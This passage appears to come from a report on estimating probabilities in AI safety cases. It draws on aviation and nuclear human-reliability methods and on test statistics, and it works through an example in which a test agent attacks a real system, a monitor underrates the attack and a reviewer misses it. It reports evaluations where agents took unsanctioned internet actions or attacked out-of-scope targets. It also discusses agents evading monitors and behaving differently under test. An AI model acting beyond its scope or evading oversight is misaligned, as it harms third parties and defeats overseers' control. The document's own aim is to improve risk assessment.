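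Other philosophers dispute the standard Elga applies. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that his assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Moss's *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) goes further and counts people's intuitions about such sequences as evidence for imprecise beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if nobody had a good rule for acting on ranges, that would not show that the evidence supports a single number. This reply seems right, because Elga's example reveals a difficulty in deciding, whereas Joyce's argument is about what the evidence justifies.

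A more practical reason to prefer single numbers is that organisers can reward people for reporting them honestly. Suppose an expert believes that step E has a probability of 0.1, and the penalty is the square of the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the step occurs and 0 if it does not. The expected penalty is 0.09 for reporting 0.1, 0.10 for reporting 0, and 0.13 for reporting 0.3. The expert does best by reporting 0.1, the honest answer. Statisticians call such a penalty a strictly proper scoring rule. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a proof that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. A developer who wants to build a track record for its experts would therefore do well to ask for single numbers on questions that events will soon settle, even if the safety case reports a range.

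The dispute matters less for a safety case than it might seem. Elga's claim is about the beliefs of a perfectly rational person, and he does not claim that everyone with the same evidence must have the same probability. On his view, two analysts with the same evidence could give step C probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5, and both might be rational. A reviewer therefore needs a reason to accept the author's figure over the other one, beyond the fact that the author holds it.

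### How a withheld probability can become zero

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, declines to quantify human error. Its *System Design and Analysis* (Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, 2024) is guidance on how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe, though they may use other methods. For combinations of failures that would be catastrophic, the target is a probability on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour, and the analysis usually includes a probability calculation.

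Pilots appear in many of these analyses because a failure that the crew handles correctly may do no harm. The FAA does not currently consider quantitative assessments of flightcrew errors feasible (paragraph 8.1). It still lets a manufacturer take credit for correct crew action, in calculations as well as in qualitative arguments, provided the action does not demand exceptional skill or strength or jeopardise the crew's other safety tasks (paragraph 8.2). Taking credit means assuming that the crew will respond satisfactorily. An earlier paragraph allows this if the crew can recognise the failure and the response does not cause excessive workload. If the crew cannot be expected to manage the response, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

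A calculation that treats the crew's response as accomplished has the same effect as setting the probability of crew error to zero, even though the FAA does not write that crews never err. Suppose, with invented figures, that a combination of failures occurs once in a million flight hours and is catastrophic unless the crew responds correctly. If crews fail to do so once in 1,000 times, the combination meets the target of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours. If they fail once in 100 times, the rate is ten times the target. A calculation that gives the crew full credit adds nothing to the total for this combination in either case.

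The rule usefully stops a manufacturer from justifying a poor design with an optimistic figure for pilot error. It also requires evidence, since engineers, pilots and human factors specialists have to check that the crew will receive and recognise the warning and can act in time. They must also consider what happens if the crew responds wrongly or not at all. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the agency to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times. The rule's weakness is that the specialists can only accept an action as reasonable or reject it. Once they accept it, the calculation no longer distinguishes a task that crews get wrong once in 100 times from one that they get wrong once in 100,000.

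The FAA treats other unknowns more cautiously and does not let a missing probability make an aircraft look safer. A manufacturer should usually assume a probability of 1 for flight in conditions that the aircraft is designed to meet, such as very low visibility. It can use a lower figure if the guidance lists one or if statistically valid data or service experience supports it. For some emergency evacuation equipment, the agency considers the possible circumstances too varied for anyone to determine a probability, so it exempts the equipment from the probability requirements and demands particular design features or reliability tests instead.

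A similar zero is easy to overlook in an AI safety case. The running example assumes that a reviewer who takes the alert seriously always stops the run in time. The table contains no probability for a reviewer who reads the alert correctly but acts too late, which gives that failure a probability of zero. Collman and colleagues make the same complaint about whole categories of risk. An author who withholds a probability should therefore say so where the number would have gone, and check that the total is not calculated as if success were certain.

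### Five tests for a step

Neither philosophical camp would want an author to present a hunch as a measurement. An author who wants to put a probability on a step can ask five questions, and a reviewer can ask them again:

- Has the author defined the task and its conditions well enough for two people to agree when the step could have happened and whether it did?
- Do records or experiments show how often it happens under similar conditions?
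- Do people who estimate the probability separately arrive at similar figures?
- Would the figure still hold after a change of model or staff, or could the developer measure it again before relying on it?
- Can the author rule out that someone, or some model, will change its behaviour in response to the estimate?

The data can come from a similar system rather than an identical one. The FAA accepts such experience if the manufacturer accounts for differences in design, use and environment. If the manufacturer cannot validate an important assumption, the agency asks it to be more cautious in the analysis or the design, or to show that the conclusion would hold anyway.

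If the evidence is enough to determine a probability, people who estimate it separately should give similar answers, so a wide spread is a sign that the evidence is not enough. But agreement may only reflect shared reading, as with separately drawn fault trees. When the estimators disagree, the safety case should report their individual answers, because averaging hides the disagreement and can introduce errors. Suppose two experts both believe that the failures in steps D and E are unrelated. One gives each failure a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The average for each failure is 1/2, which implies a 1/4 chance of both if they are unrelated. But the experts' own probabilities for both failures are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18, slightly more than 1/4. The averaged opinion therefore treats the failures as linked, although neither expert thinks they are.

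The question about reactions to the estimate is the easiest to forget, because equipment such as pumps doesn't react to estimates. Touzet and colleagues give the example of attackers who send deceptive messages to get past a detector. The attackers learn from their first 100 failures before making the 101st attempt, so a success rate measured on the first 100 underestimates the risk of an eventual breach. Friendly parties react too. If managers learn that reviewers dismiss only one real alert in ten, they may give each reviewer more alerts to handle, and the figure will then no longer apply.

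The running example fares as follows. A "yes" means that a developer could reasonably obtain the evidence.

| Question | A: open route | B: missed check | C: agent attacks real system | D: monitor underrates it | E: reviewer dismisses alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined task and conditions | Yes | Yes | Only in part | Yes | Only if workload is specified |
| Relevant frequency data | Yes, from set-up records | Yes, from planted faults | No | Yes, from trial attacks | Only from unannounced drills |
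| Separate estimates agree | Probably | Probably | Unlikely | Probably | Doubtful |
| Holds after changes | Until the procedure changes | Until the check changes | No | For one version | Doubtful |
| Nobody reacts to the estimate | Mostly | Mostly | Doubtful | If the agent is not evasive | No |
| **Can it carry a number?** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes, for a fixed version** | **Not yet** |

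Steps A and B can each be given a probability. For A, an engineer can try to connect each newly prepared test machine to an address outside the approved list and record the result. If the true rate is 1 in 100, 1,000 set-ups should reveal about ten open routes. The developer has to count set-ups rather than runs, because many runs can share one open route. For B, the developer can deliberately leave routes open in an isolated network and count how many the check misses. The staff doing the check must not know which machines have the planted fault. The developer should reassess both figures if staff begin to rely on the check and prepare the machines less carefully.

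Step D passes with a restriction. The developer can show a fixed version of the monitoring model a varied set of attacks and count how often it rates them as permitted. The developer should not have used these attacks to build or tune the monitor. After updating the monitor, the developer can repeat the trial before relying on the old figure. The result applies to this path because the agent in step C sincerely believes its target is part of the test. An agent trying to avoid detection would choose its actions with the monitor in mind, so a reviewer could learn little from the figure about how often that agent would succeed.

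Step E is harder because how a reviewer responds depends heavily on conditions, such as whether a shift brings five alerts or 500 and whether the reviewer has a clear description of the test. Drills could provide data if the developer added realistic alerts to the ordinary queue without warning the reviewers and recorded the workload each time. Until the developer has done this with the staffing it will actually use, a figure of 0.1 is a guess, because reviewers may respond quite differently under pressure.

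Step C cannot be given a probability. An observer could tell from its wording what to look for, but the circumstances that might mislead an agent are open-ended, as the coincidence of names and the date 2026 showed. Anthropic traced its three incidents to six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate is not an estimate of C, because estimating C would require the number of runs that began with an open route. Even with the right total, the rate would combine models that behaved differently, since only one of the three stopped when it realised that its target was real. A new model could behave differently from all three. It might also act more carefully when it suspects a test, in which case the measured rate would be too low for runs in which it does not suspect one.

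An author who cannot support a probability for C or E should at least not count it as zero. One cautious option is to assume a probability of 1, as the FAA does for foreseeable flight conditions. If the five steps were independent, the invented figures would give one harmful run in 2 million. Setting C and E to 1 raises that to one in 10,000. Over 100,000 test runs, the expected number of harmful runs rises from 0.05 to 10, entirely because of the two figures the developer has the least evidence for.

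## Estimating how often people err

In step E of the running example, a reviewer dismisses a real alert. The developer can't credibly estimate how likely this is until it runs realistic drills. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem, because serious accidents are too rare for them to measure how often operators make a particular mistake. They use human reliability analysis to estimate a human error probability, which is the chance that a person fails at a defined task under defined conditions.

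### From a task to an error rate

Most methods follow the same steps. The analyst first defines the task, including what counts as failure and how much time the person has. The analyst then takes a base error rate for that kind of task and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure, training, the interface and stress. Finally, the analyst allows for recovery, the chance that someone notices the error and corrects it before it does harm.

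The methods differ mainly in where the base rate comes from. With THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), analysts break a task into small actions, such as reading a dial or turning a switch, and look up an error rate for each. THERP also has formulas for how one error affects the chance of the next. Dawson (2007) notes in *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events* that the tables for simple actions use data from outside the nuclear industry.

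HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) is coarser. The analyst picks one of a few general task types and then judges how strongly each adverse condition applies. A shortage of time, for example, can multiply the error rate by up to 11. An analyst who thinks half of this effect applies uses a multiplier of 1 + 0.5 × (11 − 1) = 6.

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) uses only two base error rates, one for thinking and one for acting, and adjusts them for eight conditions. Boring and Blackman, who traced the origins of its figures, call the calculation especially straightforward. Most of the multipliers come from THERP, so a reviewer should not treat agreement between SPAR-H and THERP as independent confirmation.

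### A worked estimate for the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer receives a low-priority alert that an agent has connected to an address outside the approved list. The reviewer has ten minutes to decide whether the address belongs to the test and, if it does not, to stop the run. The reviewer's task fails if a run that should be stopped continues.

SPAR-H assigns a base error rate of 0.01 to "diagnosis", which covers all the thinking from gathering information to deciding what to do, and 0.001 to "action", which covers carrying out the decision, such as pressing the right button. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) advises analysts to include both unless they can justify leaving one out, because people rarely act without some thought.

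The next table shows ratings for the reviewer's diagnosis. The ratings are invented, but the multipliers come from the SPAR-H worksheets that the NRC published in 2005.

| Condition | Rating for this reviewer | Multiplier | Other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Slightly more than needed | 1 | 10 if barely enough, 0.1 if there is extra time |
| Stress | Ordinary | 1 | 2 if high, 5 if extreme |
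| Complexity | Moderate: the reviewer must compare a network log with the test description | 2 | 5 if high, 0.1 if the diagnosis is obvious |
| Experience and training | Adequate | 1 | 10 if low, 0.5 if high |
| Procedures | Poor: the instructions for checking an address are ambiguous | 5 | 20 if incomplete, 50 if missing |
| Interface | Adequate | 1 | 10 if poor, 50 if misleading |
| Fitness for duty | Rested and well | 1 | 5 if degraded |
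| Work processes | Ordinary | 1 | 2 if poor, 0.8 if good |

The diagnosis part is 0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.1. The action part stays at 0.001 if all its conditions are ordinary, so the total is 0.101. Only the 0.1 belongs to step E. The other 0.001 is the probability that a reviewer takes the alert seriously but fails to stop the run, which the running example treats as impossible. The 0.1 matches the running example's figure, but this isn't evidence for that figure, because both it and the ratings are invented.

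Whaley and colleagues warn against counting the same influence twice. If the address is hard to check only because the instructions are ambiguous, the analyst should rate complexity or procedures as a problem, but not both. Counting only the procedures halves the diagnosis part to 0.05.

Another analyst might object that the interface is not adequate, because the monitoring model has labelled an attack as low priority. If the analyst rates the interface as poor, the three adverse multipliers come to 2 × 5 × 10 = 100, and multiplying by the base rate would give a probability of 1. When three or more conditions are adverse, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction that keeps the result below 1:

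probability = base rate × m / (base rate × (m − 1) + 1),

where m is the product of the multipliers. With m = 100 the result is about 0.50. If the analyst calls the interface misleading instead of poor, m is 500 and the result about 0.83. Two defensible judgements, about double counting and about the label, have moved the estimate for the same reviewer from 0.05 to 0.83.

SPAR-H also has a gap similar to the FAA's full credit for crews. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to choose "insufficient information" when they cannot judge a condition, which gives a multiplier of 1, the same as for an ordinary condition. An analyst who knows nothing about the reviewers' workload therefore gets the same number as one who has checked that it is reasonable. A safety case that uses SPAR-H should list which ratings are based on evidence and which are defaults.

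The analyst can then consider recovery, meaning that someone corrects the error in time. Suppose a second alert appears when the agent starts to copy a database, and half the time this leads someone to stop the run before any data leaves. The chance of an uncorrected error falls from 0.1 to 0.05. To justify this reduction, the author has to show when the second alert arrives, how clearly it differs from the first, and how much time is left to act. Even then, a reviewer who has just decided that the activity is part of the exercise may interpret the second alert the same way. The running example has no second alert, so its author could not claim this reduction.

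### How the predictions compared with real crews

Researchers have tested these methods against the performance of licensed reactor crews. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* summarises the largest test, in which 14 crews worked through four simulated accidents at the Halden laboratory in Norway. Two began with a ruptured tube in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The other two began with the loss of that separate supply. Each kind of accident had a simple and a complex version.

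Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods to predict how likely crews were to fail at defined tasks in these accidents. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance. The staff who analysed the crews' performance had not seen the predictions, and the group that assessed the predictions did not see the crews' results until it had finished its review.

One task was to identify the steam generator with the ruptured tube and isolate it. All 14 crews succeeded in the simple version. In the complex version, the radiation readings that normally reveal the rupture had failed, and seven of the same 14 crews did not complete the task. An error rate for this task therefore means little without a description of the conditions.

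Different methods gave very different predictions for the same task, although all the teams had received detailed descriptions of it. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* describes the dispersion of the calculated and experimental results as "close to three digits", which apparently means a factor approaching 1,000. Some teams gave low error probabilities to the tasks that crews found hardest. Many ranked the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty, or gave similar probabilities to easy and hard tasks.

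Fourteen crews are enough to show that a prediction for a hard task was far too optimistic. If the true failure rate were 10%, seven or more of the 14 crews would fail in only about one experiment in 5,500. They reveal much less about easy tasks. All 14 crews succeeded on the simple version, but that would happen about one time in 20 even if the true failure rate were 19%, and the result is also compatible with rates of 1%, 0.1% or far less. The safety case for an AI system often needs estimates of failure rates this low, where the study could neither confirm nor refute the methods.

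The errors did not all go in one direction. No method gave consistently high or consistently low probabilities, and the NRC draws the lesson that regulators should not assume a particular method is cautious by nature. This matters to an author who would like to call a SPAR-H figure "conservative" and use it as an upper bound. In its NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*

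The agency (2005) accepts a cautious estimate where it is enough for the decision, but insists that the analyst first do enough work to know that the estimate is cautious.

The study also shows that some of the optimism arose because some teams left out the thinking part of the hardest tasks, and others described many of the problems that crews went on to have but did not raise the error probability to match. A reviewer of a safety case can check for this second fault without special data, by comparing the description of each task with its error probability.

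Most teams' predictions about recovery erred in the other direction and were too pessimistic. In the loss-of-water accidents, crews had to start an emergency method of cooling before the steam generators ran dry. Every crew that missed this deadline still started the cooling before the core would have been damaged. These teams had assumed that the first failure would make the second much more likely, but the crews had received new information in the meantime. An analyst should therefore ask what a person will learn after the first error, as well as whether the same person is still in charge.

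A later study in a US plant's simulator gave each method to more than one team to test whether they would get the same answer, which the international study had not done. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) covers both studies, including these comparisons within a method. The results differed between teams as well as between methods, so a reviewer cannot tell from the method named in a safety case what another analyst would have found. In 2006, the NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* had already listed inconsistency between practitioners as a frequent criticism. A developer can measure the problem with little effort by having two analysts rate the same task separately.

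### Why misunderstandings are the hard case

Some analysts estimate errors from response times. They assume that the times follow a lognormal curve, in which most people respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer, and they calculate the chance that a person has not responded by the deadline:

P(no response) = 1 − Φ(ln(T / T½) / σ),

where T is the time available, T½ the median response time, σ the spread of the times on a logarithmic scale, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose reviewers take a median of five minutes and σ is 0.7. With 30 minutes available, about 0.5% will not have responded. With 60 minutes, the figure falls to about 0.02%.

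Extra time helps a slow reviewer, but not one who has misread the alert and closed it. Dawson points out that the data behind curves of failure rate against available time left out operators who had misdiagnosed the situation. If 5% of reviewers mistake the attack for part of the exercise, the true failure rate will level off near 5% however long the deadline, while the curve keeps falling towards zero.

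Nobody can list every possible error of commission, so ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) is designed to search for situations in which a wrong action would look right. As Dawson describes it, a team that includes operators and trainers first writes down how an accident would normally unfold and what the crew would see. The team then identifies actions that would make things worse and looks for departures from the normal course that could make those actions seem correct. It considers failed instruments, procedures that do not fit, habits from training, and informal rules such as acting before the automatic system does.

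A situation of this kind is called an error-forcing context, although it only makes the error more likely. The team estimates the probability of each context and of the wrong action within it, then adds up the products:

P(error) = sum over all contexts of P(context) × P(wrong action in that context).

For the reviewer, one context could be a real company that shares its name with the fictional target. Suppose this applies to 2% of all alerts, and that reviewers dismiss 60% of those but only 5% of the rest. Overall, they dismiss 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 6%, of alerts. On the path in the running example, however, an agent has already mistaken a real system for part of the test, possibly because of the shared name. If half of the alerts on this path involve a shared name, reviewers dismiss 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 33%, of them. A rate measured on ordinary alerts would be far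 too low for this path.

The search can find real traps, but experts also suspect traps where there are none. In a trial that Dawson recounts, a team proposed two contexts and tried both on a crew in a simulator. In the first, a pressure gauge stuck at a plausible value, and the crew shut off the cooling pumps too early. One operator had realised the gauge might have failed but did not say so. In the second, the team disabled the alarm for an empty water tank, but the crew watched the tank's level anyway and made no error.

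The probabilities in ATHEANA come from experts, who estimate how often crews would fail in conditions ranging from the best to the worst. In Dawson's example, four experts judged how often a crew would fail to isolate a stuck-open valve within 30 minutes. Their middle estimates ran from 0.02 to 0.08, and they agreed on 0.05. For fairly bad conditions, at the 90th percentile, one expert gave 0.1 and another 0.8, and the group settled on 0.5. ATHEANA is designed to find bad conditions like these, but the agreed figure doesn't show that the experts' estimates for them differed by a factor of eight.

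The NRC has since developed another method, IDHEAS-ECA. Its users choose from a set of ways thinking can fail and draw on compiled data about human error. This is more specific than SPAR-H, which uses a single base rate for every kind of diagnosis, but they still have to recognise which of these failures is likely in a given situation.

### What carries over to people who supervise AI

The steps of the analysis carry over to AI better than its numbers do. An AI developer can define the reviewer's task, look for misleading situations and ask what would prompt the reviewer to correct an error. But the NRC describes the results of the Halden study as mainly valid for actions in reactor control rooms, where licensed operators work in crews and follow written emergency procedures. A person who reviews an agent's activity may work alone and follow instructions that the developer wrote recently,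 so SPAR-H's base rate of 0.01 may not apply.

Better data may be slow to arrive. Researchers have studied human error in nuclear power, aviation and healthcare for decades, but Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, find that a shortage of good data and a reliance on expert judgement still limit this work.

People who supervise AI can also make two kinds of error that the older tables do not cover. They can follow a wrong answer from an AI system, which psychologists call automation bias, or override a right one. In Step E, the reviewer makes the first kind of error by accepting the monitoring model's rating of the attack as permitted. If the model had instead raised an urgent alert about the attack and the reviewer had closed it as a false alarm, the reviewer would have made the second.

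The nearest evidence from Halden on the first failure comes from the complex loss-of-water accident, in which two of the three readings of the steam generators' water level were wrong. Crews could see the trend of the levels, but some were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply that they did not question the readings. A reviewer working through a long queue could miss a contradiction in the same way. The reviewer may be even more likely to miss it, because a language model can supply a persuasive explanation of why the activity is harmless, while a faulty gauge shows only a wrong number.

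Dismissing a correct alert is tempting when attacks are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains an attack, and the monitoring model raises an urgent alert for 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless runs. Only about one urgent alert in 100 is then real. A reviewer who closed every alert would be right about 99% of the time but would miss every attack.

The same arithmetic makes approval rates hard to interpret. Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Suppose users approve 950 of 1,000 requests, and ten of the requests are dangerous. The 50 refusals could include all ten dangerous requests or none of them. A high approval rate may therefore reflect careless users or well-behaved agents, and a developer can't tell which without knowing which requests users should have approved.

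A developer could measure both failures by planting four kinds of case in the reviewers' ordinary queue: attacks that the monitoring model flags, attacks that it rates as permitted, harmless activity that it flags, and harmless activity that it rates as permitted. Only attacks that the model rates as permitted provide data for step E. Pooling them with flagged attacks would overstate the reviewers' accuracy at that step, because the model's answer helps reviewers on flagged attacks.

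Suppose reviewers dismiss 12 of 40 planted attacks that the model had rated as permitted. The estimate for step E is then 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 47%. The interval is still wide, but it comes from data on the developer's own reviewers and excludes the invented 0.1. It accounts only for chance variation. If attacks are much more common in the drill than in daily work, reviewers may become more suspicious than usual, and the real dismissal rate could be higher.

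The developer should report the rates for both failures, because a change that reduces one can increase the other. Training reviewers to distrust the monitoring model might help them catch more of the attacks it misses, but also make them close more of its correct alerts. Until a drill has measured these rates, an author could use SPAR-H to identify which conditions affect the reviewer most, but should not treat its estimate as a measured rate when calculating the path's probability. If the author assumed that the reviewer always fails, that probability would be only 1.2 times as high as with the SPAR-H estimate of 0.83, but 20 times as high as with the estimate of 0.05.

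## Estimating how often models err

A developer can run a model thousands of times on the same kind of task, which nobody can do with a reactor crew. For some steps, this makes error rates easier to measure for models than for people. But past failures predict future ones only if the trials contain the same mix of situations as the use that the safety case covers, and the model behaves in them as it would in that use.

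### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a developer shows the monitoring model from step D a series of n attacks, and it raises an urgent alert every time. The rate at which it underrates attacks may still be above zero. If that rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

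For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the upper limit is about 1%, because a monitor that underrated 1% of attacks would get through 300 of them without a mistake only about one time in 20. Supporting a claimed error rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials.

One failure among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If the developer then retrains the monitor to fix the problem, the count starts again from zero.

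Repeated runs of the same test provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. METR, a research organisation that measures which tasks AI agents can complete, runs each agent several times on many of its tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of these data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. A developer who tests a monitor on 30 different attacks, ten times each, may therefore have evidence closer to 30 trials than to 300. If the monitor catches every attack, 30 trials support an upper limit of only about 10% on its miss rate.

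### Failures too rare for testing

Engineers faced the limits of this arithmetic long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, one copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average, and a single failure would give a very imprecise estimate of the rate.

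Extrapolating from past improvement doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise argue that the requirements for the most critical software are often beyond what anyone can demonstrate. A record without failures is weak evidence that a system will keep working. If someone starts by treating every failure rate from zero upwards as equally likely, and then watches a system run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only one half. The international standard IEC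 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety-related software but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also recognises that showing very high reliability in this way is very difficult.

AI developers have one advantage in testing, because many AI tasks are short and a developer can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel. Butler and Finelli note that testing becomes feasible for a system that makes decisions rarely and can be tested much faster than it operates. With one decision a day and a tenth of a second per test, the 1.1 million years shrink to about 1.3 years. OpenAI describes a simulation for its GPT-6 Astra model that used more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. A test of that size with no failures would support an upper limit of about 1 in 18,000 on the failure rate.

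That is enough for many single steps, but far too little for a claim about catastrophe. Showing that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10 million, the limit in the shortened safety case at the start, would take about 30 million years of operation without one.

### An interval from real data

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before and after release. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation of seven models, in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. A standard way to allow for chance, the Wilson interval, keeps every rate p that the result does not contradict:

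|10/122 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / 122).

If the true rate is p, an observed rate will differ from p by no more than the expression on the right about 95% of the time. Solving for p gives an interval from about 4.5% to 14%.

This figure has a usable total, unlike Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, which gave them the opportunity to act on outside systems.

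However, the 8% average does not match any individual model's rate. AISI reports 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All of Sol's unsanctioned actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions were of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
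| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the others less, the average would have been higher without any model behaving differently. The intervals are also too narrow because they assume independent runs. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so one run could make unsanctioned actions more likely in another.

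The test conditions are a stronger reason not to apply the figure to ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it appear impossible within the intended scope. The agents had no instructions to limit their internet activity. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

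The rate might be far lower with the filters on and an easier task. But 122 runs of one exercise could easily miss conditions that would trigger the behaviour in the same models at a bank or a hospital. A safety case could use AISI's result as evidence that the behaviour is possible, and as an estimate of its rate in a very similar exercise with the same models. It should not multiply 8% by the expected number of customer runs.

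### Rates that change with the version and the test

Two months after that incident, AISI published a comparison of Sol with an early version of its successor, Astra. The Next Web reported that Astra attacked targets outside its scope in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The developer's cyber filters were again off. A developer who had used Sol's rate to estimate Astra's would have underestimated it by a factor of almost five.

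A test by the developer, OpenAI, gave the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test, which was prompted by the Hugging Face incident and evaluates whether models go beyond their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluation, July 2026 | 3% | Not included |
| AISI's simulation, September 2026 | 6.3% | 29.2% |
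| OpenAI's scope test, September 2026 | 48% | 0% |

Sol's rate ranges from 3% to 48% across the three tests. These figures don't contradict each other, because the tests counted different actions under different conditions. But a reader who saw only one row might have been confident about which model was safer.

It isn't clear what caused the reversal. OpenAI may have corrected the specific weakness that its own test measures, while AISI's simulation gave the model a different incentive to misbehave. A developer that has used a test to guide training should expect a better result on that test than on an unfamiliar one. A reviewer could therefore ask for results on at least one test that the developer did not build or train against, and should ask how many runs were used to calculate any rate of 0%. With no failures in 100 runs, the true rate could still be about 3%.

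### Long tasks

Most tests are shorter than the work developers hope to give agents. The simplest way to extrapolate is to assume a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Ord (2025) proposed this model for METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Here a task's length is the time a skilled person would need for it, not the time the agent takes.

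If the hazard is λ per minute, the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−λt). Let T be the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Then λ = ln 2 / T, and the chance of success is 0.5^(t/T). Setting this equal to 0.99 gives

t = T × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ T/69.

If an agent fails at a constant rate during a task, doubling the task's length squares its chance of success. An agent with a 90% chance on a one-hour task would have an 81% chance on a two-hour one. An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes, and 99.9% only on tasks of about 52 seconds, or 1/693 of ten hours.

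Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the curve METR had used, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. Success should fall off in this way if a long task consists of many small ones and failing any of them means failing the whole task. But if the curve is right, an agent's 80% length should be about a third of its 50% length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which presents METR's results, Kwa and colleagues (2025) put the 80% lengths at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% lengths. They also say that their data are too limited to measure lengths at very high success rates, such as 95%.

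Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to the same data, which allows the hazard to change as tasks get longer:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the scale and κ the direction. A κ of 1 means a constant hazard, a lower value a falling one and a higher value a rising one. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best, and about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord, who withdrew the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

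For a given T, a falling hazard means that more of the failures occur on short tasks, so it is less reassuring than it may sound. The next table shows an agent with a T of ten hours. The two curves with adjustable shapes both use an 80% length of two hours, in line with METR's results.

| Curve | 80% success | 99% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes | 52 seconds |
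| METR's curve (log-logistic) | 2 hours | 2.9 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Weibull | 2 hours | 1.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit about equally well, with each fitting better for seven models. The data come mostly from the middle of the range, where the curves nearly coincide, but a safety case usually depends on the right-hand columns. In the fits Ord compares, the 99% length on the Weibull curve is a twentieth of that on METR's, and he calls such lengths "deeply uncertain".

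The evidence for a falling hazard is open to doubt because it comes from comparing different tasks. If half of all tasks carry a 1% chance of failure in each hour and the other half a 50% chance, 25.5% of attempts at one-hour tasks fail. Two-hour tasks then have 17% fewer successes than one-hour tasks, and three-hour tasks have 11% fewer than two-hour tasks. The hazard is constant within each kind of task, but it seems to fall because the easy kind makes up a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proves that curves like METR's cannot rule out a constant or even a rising hazard within each task.

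Zhao looks instead at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. If the hazard is constant within a task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. In METR's data, pairs of runs by several leading models succeeded more often than that, which suggests that the hazard rises within a task. But in the newer of two data releases, the result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks on which METR had timed people. The result also assumes that repeated runs are independent, and it could mean only that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people take. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code but reports having checked the results.

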